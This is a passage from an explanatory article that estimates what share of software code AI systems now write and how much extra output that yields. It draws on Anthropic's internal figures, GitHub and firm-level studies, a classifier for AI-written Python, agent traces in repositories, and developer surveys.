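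Anthropic's own data allow a test, because the company published a volume as well as a share. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. (The introduction to the same article compares with 2021–2025 instead, which can't give exactly the same multiple, because output was already rising in 2025.) With a Claude share of at least 80%, the rest is at most:

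8 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.6 times the 2024 output

Taken literally, Anthropic's count implies that engineers could be producing up to 60% more code without Claude than in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of it. That is implausible at a company where some engineers have stopped writing code altogether. The count is more plausible if much of the code not credited to Claude is auto-generated, or is Claude's work that the software failed to attribute, as the footnote suggests.

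The eightfold rise also limits the share of lines that people can be typing. Even if engineers still typed as many lines as they merged in 2024, they would be typing only 12.5% of the total. If they typed a tenth as many, the figure would be just over 1%. By mid-2026, Cherny's "pretty much 100%" could therefore have been close to true of typing, even though Anthropic could attribute only something over 80% of merged lines to Claude.

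### How much faster the work goes

Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. But the company probably would not have done it without AI, so it doesn't mean that existing projects finished sooner.

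For a more direct measure, the company polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. It asked how their output with Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, compared with what they would have produced without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

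Amodei's estimate was far lower. He told Patel in early 2026 that coding models were giving a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. That earlier period was only shortly before he claimed the 90% and, reportedly, the tenfold productivity. The two later estimates can be reconciled if he meant the pace of the company as a whole. If a fifth of the work that sets that pace becomes four times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the overall speed is:

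1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.18

That is a gain of 18%. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get, which programmers call Amdahl's law.

### More code and finished software

Two large studies from 2026 measured how much of the extra code turns into finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, since many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. It then compared how each person's output changed.

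Code completion raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by only 30%.

The gap between lines changed and releases was widest for agents that work alongside the developer. These agents raised the number of lines changed by 741%, to about 8.4 times the earlier level, while releases rose by 20%. The growth in lines is very close to Anthropic's eightfold increase. Anthropic's engineers may well get more out of their extra code than the average GitHub user, but an eightfold increase in lines can come with only a small gain in finished software.

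The economists explain the gap with a model in which code passes through stages, from lines to files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. People have to put in work at each stage, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A* and people do no more work at the next, output there grows by:

[*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *θ* is the weight of the incoming code, and *ρ* reflects how easily code can replace human work. The data on completion are best fit by *θ* = 0.75 and *ρ* = −3. With those values, even an unlimited supply of lines would raise the number of files by only 59%, and after the remaining stages, releases would rise by about 9%. A tool that only writes lines could therefore bring AI's share of code close to 100% while hardly changing how much software is released. Agents increase releases more because they also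 help with the later stages. The economists acknowledge that the model is a simplification, but its prediction is close to the measured effect of completion on releases, which is 10%.

The study covers public repositories, so it misses most of the software that companies write for themselves. It could measure releases only for the minority of developers who had made at least one before adopting the tool. It may also understate what newer models can do, since Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply after a stronger model came out in November 2025.

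App stores show a similar pattern. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not grow. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users have no more attention to give.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million work events from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and records from task-tracking systems. Because firms adopted AI at different times, the economists could compare recent adopters with firms that had not yet adopted it. This works if the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way.

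After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These effects are smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they are averages across all of a firm's engineers, including those who rarely use the tools. The number of completed tasks hardly changed, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks had not become larger either, according to a model that predicted how long each would take.

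Chen and Stratton found that code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check every proposed change before it can be merged.

Automated review can relieve the pressure, but it has drawbacks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. After ten months, they were merging twice as many pull requests. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many, automated review soon covered more of the code than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, but it reflects only the faults that somebody noticed.

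## Estimates from outside the companies

Outsiders judge public code by its style, look for marks that coding agents leave in repositories, or ask developers, because they can't read a company's editor logs or run its attribution software. The best-known study based on style estimated that AI wrote 29% of the new Python functions that developers in the United States published at the end of 2024.

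### How a classifier recognises AI code

That estimate comes from a classifier, a model that predicts from the text of code whether AI wrote it. *Who is using AI to code?*, a June 2025 preprint by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, explains how the team built it. They worked with functions, self-contained blocks of code that each do one job, and first needed examples whose origin was certain.

The human examples came mostly from GitHub code written in 2018, before capable code models existed. Programming styles change, so the team added functions from HumanEval and HumanEval-X, two later collections of hand-written problems for testing models. The combined set had about 4,000 human-written functions.

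To get AI examples, the team asked one language model to describe each human-written function in English, including its inputs and outputs. A second model then wrote a new function from that description alone. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. Because the human and AI versions did roughly the same job, the classifier had to learn differences of style instead of subject. Using two models also made the AI version less likely to copy features of the original.

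The team then took GraphCodeBERT, an existing model that represents code by its words, its comments and the way data moves between variables, and trained it further to label functions as human or AI. They used 80% of the examples for training and the other 20% for testing, where the classifier reached an AUC of 0.964. This means it rates a random AI function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human function about 96% of the time.

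Even a good classifier gives a biased share if someone simply counts the functions it flags. It flags some human functions by mistake (false positives) and misses some AI ones. Daniotti and colleagues therefore measured both error rates on functions of known origin and corrected the count:

AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose, in round numbers, that the classifier correctly flags 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones. If it flags 33.2% of all functions, the corrected AI share is (0.332 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 29%.

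The years before AI tools are a good test of this correction, because the true AI share is known to be about zero. The corrected US share was about 0% in 2020 and rose sharply after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which is hard to explain as a fault in the classifier.

### Whose code the study covers

The team assigned developers to countries using the locations listed in their GitHub profiles, and compared each country's total with one based on internet addresses. They analysed the Python commits of everyone they could place in the United States. To save computing time, they sampled 2,000 programmers from each of the other five countries.

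Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a press release from the Vienna institute that led the research, gives these shares for the end of 2024:

| Country | AI share of new Python functions |
|---|---|
| United States | 29% |
| France | 24% |
| Germany | 23% |
| India | 20% |
| Russia | 15% |
| China | 12% |

The US share was about 5% in 2022. The figure for China is probably the least reliable, because many Chinese programmers use a rival platform, Gitee, and those who publish on GitHub may not be typical.

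The press release rounds 29% up to "almost one-third" in its headline and "around one-third" in its text. The headline also omits that the result covers only Python functions in the United States, so it appears to describe all new software code.

*Science* published the study in January 2026, as *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), with a different sample and some different conclusions.

| | Preprint, June 2025 | *Science*, January 2026 |
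|---|---|---|
| Commits | 80 million | over 30 million |
| Developers | 200,000 | 160,097 |
| US share, end of 2024 | 30.1% | 29% |
| AI share, least and most experienced developers | 41% and 28% | 37% and 27% |
| Estimated gain in output | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Value to the US economy per year | $9.6–14.4 billion | $23–38 billion |

The estimated US share hardly changed between the preprint and the published version, but the conclusion about experience reversed. The preprint suggested that AI might narrow the gap between junior and senior programmers, because juniors used it more. In the published version, only experienced developers produced more with AI, so the gap may widen.

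Both versions estimate the gain in output by comparing the same developer's commits at times of lower and higher AI use. This controls for fixed differences between developers, but a developer who starts an ambitious project may both use more AI and commit more, which would inflate the estimate. The preprint states that its design isn't ideal for establishing cause. Errors in measuring each person's AI use probably make the estimated gain too small.

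If the 3.6% is about right, AI mostly replaced code that people would have written anyway. Human output compared with what it would have been without AI is the growth in total output times the human share, here assuming that functions grew as much as commits:

1.036 × (1 − 0.29) ≈ 0.74

People would then have written about a quarter fewer functions themselves, with AI making up the difference and adding a little.

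### Where the 29% could be wrong

The classifier's test examples came from the same procedure as its training examples, so the AUC of 0.964 may overstate how well it performs on GitHub code, which is messier. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (2026) found that most existing tests for detectors assume a snippet is entirely human or entirely AI, so its test files mix human and AI lines. If a developer accepts an AI function, then renames the variables and rewrites the error handling, the result fits neither of Daniotti and colleagues' two classes.

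Errors of this kind could matter a lot. In the example above, the classifier flagged 33.2% of functions. If editing means that it catches only 60% of AI functions on GitHub instead of 90%, the true share is:

(0.332 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) ≈ 46%

If instead the detector catches 90% of AI code but wrongly flags 15% of today's human code, the share is 24%. Such false flags are also possible, because programmers who read AI code every day may start to write like it, and the check against code from 2020 can't detect that change.

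Newer models cause a similar problem because their code may differ in style from that of the three models in the training set. *AICD Bench*, by Orel, Azizov and colleagues, criticises earlier tests of detectors for mostly using code that resembles the training data, and offers a harder test with code from 77 models in nine programming languages. Daniotti and colleagues released their classifier's scores for code from Claude Sonnet 4, o3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 in *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026). Most of these models came out after the period the study covers, so the scores matter more for reusing the classifier than for the 29% estimate.

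The team included a function only if a commit had changed more than 80% of its lines, which leaves out small repairs to existing code. AI tools in 2024 were probably better at writing new functions than at making delicate changes to old ones, so the AI-written share of all changed lines may have been below 29%. Using Python code could also have raised the figure, because models handle Python better than many other languages.

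It is harder to judge whether the result applies to companies. About 82% of the source code on GitHub is in private repositories, according to Heise's *GitHub*, and the study covers none of it. In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues call their estimate "remarkably similar" to what Microsoft and Google had claimed, but this is weak support because Google's engineers counted characters, Microsoft's Satya Nadella was guessing, and the study counted functions.

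The most important limit today is that the data end around the start of 2025, before coding agents spread. The abstract in *Science* uses the word "currently" for the 29%, although the figure was already a year old at publication.

### The traces that agents leave

Coding agents are easier to detect than code completion because their use often leaves explicit traces in a repository, which can be found without judging the code's style. Claude Code normally adds a line to its commits naming Claude as co-author. Other agents open pull requests from branches with recognisable names, such as those beginning with "copilot/". Developers also store instructions for agents in the repository, in files with standard names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md.

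In February 2026, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 public GitHub projects for traces of 63 tools (*Agentic Much?*, 2026). They chose established projects, with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. They checked about 1,200 of the flagged files, commits and pull requests by hand and found no more than nine clear mistakes.

Agent files, or instructions to keep them out of the repository, appeared in 15,467 projects. Another 12,951 had no such files but did have commits or pull requests with an agent's mark. Together, the two groups make up 22.2% of the sample.

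The researchers also estimated how many adopters they had missed. Among projects with agent files, only 61% had visible agent commits, so the search for commits evidently overlooks many users. If it overlooks the same proportion of projects without files, the true number there is:

12,951 ÷ 0.6103 ≈ 21,220

That raises the total to 28.7% of projects. The assumption behind this figure is a guess, as the researchers admit, because developers who hide one kind of trace may be more likely to hide the other.

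These percentages measure the share of projects that have adopted agents, so they are not comparable to Daniotti and colleagues' 29%, despite being similar in size. A project counts as an adopter after a single agent commit. If a quarter of projects adopt agents, and agents make a fifth of the commits in those projects, agents make only 5% of all commits, assuming projects are equally active. Among adopters with at least some visible agent commits, agents had helped with more than half of the commits in only about one project in twenty.

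Adoption was much higher in young projects, with agent files in 26% of the newest tenth and 8% of the oldest tenth. The researchers drew their sample in August 2025, so it excludes projects started later, and the adoption rate across all active projects in February 2026 could well have been higher.

### GitHub's count of pull requests

GitHub's annual Octoverse report, published in October 2026, found that more than 40% of September's pull requests began with a draft from a detected agent, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026) puts the September number at 110 million, about six times the March number. GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories, which outside researchers can't search.

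The 40% is best read as a lower bound on agents' involvement in pull requests, because users can switch off the signatures, and many let an agent edit the files and then commit the result under their own names. Robbes and colleagues consider their own counts of agent commits too low for the same reasons.

The undetected part appears to be large, based on GitHub's figures. If the 110 million pull requests with a detected agent in September were 40% of the total, there were about 275 million that month, 165 million of them without a detected agent. The March figure for detected agents was a sixth of September's, or about 18 million. If that was 17% of the total, there were about 108 million pull requests in March, 90 million of them without a detected agent.

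| Pull requests | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected agent draft | about 18 million | 110 million |
| No detected agent | about 90 million | up to 165 million |
| Total | about 108 million | up to 275 million |

Pull requests credited to people or to software other than AI agents grew by as much as 80% in six months. People are unlikely to have sped up that much without agents. Some of the increase may come from new users or older kinds of automation, but undetected agents are a likely cause. If undetected agents account for the whole increase, agents drafted about two-thirds of September's pull requests.

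None of this gives the share of lines that agents wrote. Suppose that agents open 40 of every 100 pull requests. If theirs average 300 lines and the others 100, agents wrote 67% of the lines. If theirs average 50, they wrote 25%. Robbes and colleagues found that agent-assisted commits were larger than purely human ones, which makes the higher figure more plausible. But GitHub's 40% counts every pull request that an agent opened, including any that people later rewrote or rejected. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) goes too far in calling agents "the default way software gets written" on GitHub.

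Counts limited to public code are lower. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) tracked a million critical open-source repositories and found that the share of pull requests co-authored by an agent rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Critical projects tend to be old and have cautious maintainers, so it is unsurprising that their share is below GitHub's 17% for March.

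A public tracker shows how unstable such counts can be. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found agent marks on 32.5% of the pull requests it had sampled up to 27 September, while Amplifying (2026) reported 17.8% for the 1,990 most recent ones on 1 December. Agent use is very unlikely to have halved in two months. At September's pace, GitHub receives 1,990 pull requests in under half a minute, or 1,990 public ones in a few minutes, so the December result depends heavily on which automated jobs were running at that moment.

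The tracker also attributes 83% of the agent commits and pull requests it can identify to Claude Code. This share partly reflects how reliably each tool labels its commits and pull requests, and Amplifying warns that the tracker counts different units for different agents.

### Whether the code stays

Counting code when it is added gives little indication of how much of it remains in use. In open-source projects, code from agents such as Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Jules and Devin has had more churn than human code, meaning that it was rewritten or deleted more often.

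Churn lowers AI's share of the code that survives, though perhaps by less than one might expect. Let *s* be the AI share of new code, and let *r* be the fraction still in place after some period, for AI and for people:

AI share of surviving code = (*s* × *r*_AI) ÷ (*s* × *r*_AI + (1 − *s*) × *r*_people)

If agents write half of new lines, and 70% of their lines survive a year compared with 80% of people's, agents' share of the surviving lines is 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.40), or 47%. Only a very large difference in survival would turn a high share into a low one. If 20% of agents' lines survived instead of 70%, their share of the surviving lines would be 20%.

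Churn can have causes other than bad code. People may use agents for prototypes they always meant to replace, and agents make it easy to rewrite code that a person would have left alone. AI World found that the ratio of rejected to accepted contributions from agents had fallen, which suggests that their quality has not declined as the volume has grown.

### What developers report

Surveys can cover private code and hidden agent use, but they depend on people's estimates of their own work. The best-known surveys from 2026 all come from companies that sell tools to developers. Developers at more than 400 companies told DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, that an average of 27.4% of their code was written by AI in the first quarter and 51.9% in the second. JetBrains, which makes code editors, reported 47%, and Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, reported 42%.

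DX interprets developers' answers as the amount of work they delegate to AI, not as a measure of code output. A developer who has an agent do half of the week's tasks might answer 50%, even if those tasks account for most of the lines of code.

Averaging people's answers can also give a different result from counting code. If one developer produces 1,000 lines, 90% of them with AI, and another produces 100 lines, 10% with AI, the average answer is 50%, but AI wrote 910 of the 1,100 lines, or 83%. If heavy AI users also produce the most code, as the studies of agents on GitHub suggest, the average will understate AI's share of lines. Developers who overestimate their AI use would raise the average.

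DX's figure rose from 27.4% to 51.9% in a single quarter, nearly tripling the ratio of AI work to human work. That is too fast to take entirely at face value. Agents were spreading quickly at the time, and activity on GitHub picked up around June, so a steep rise is believable. But part of it could come from a change in who answered the survey or in what developers counted as AI's work. The JetBrains and Sonar results make a level of 40% to 50% during 2026 more credible, though all three are vendors' surveys and could easily share a bias towards developers who like new tools.
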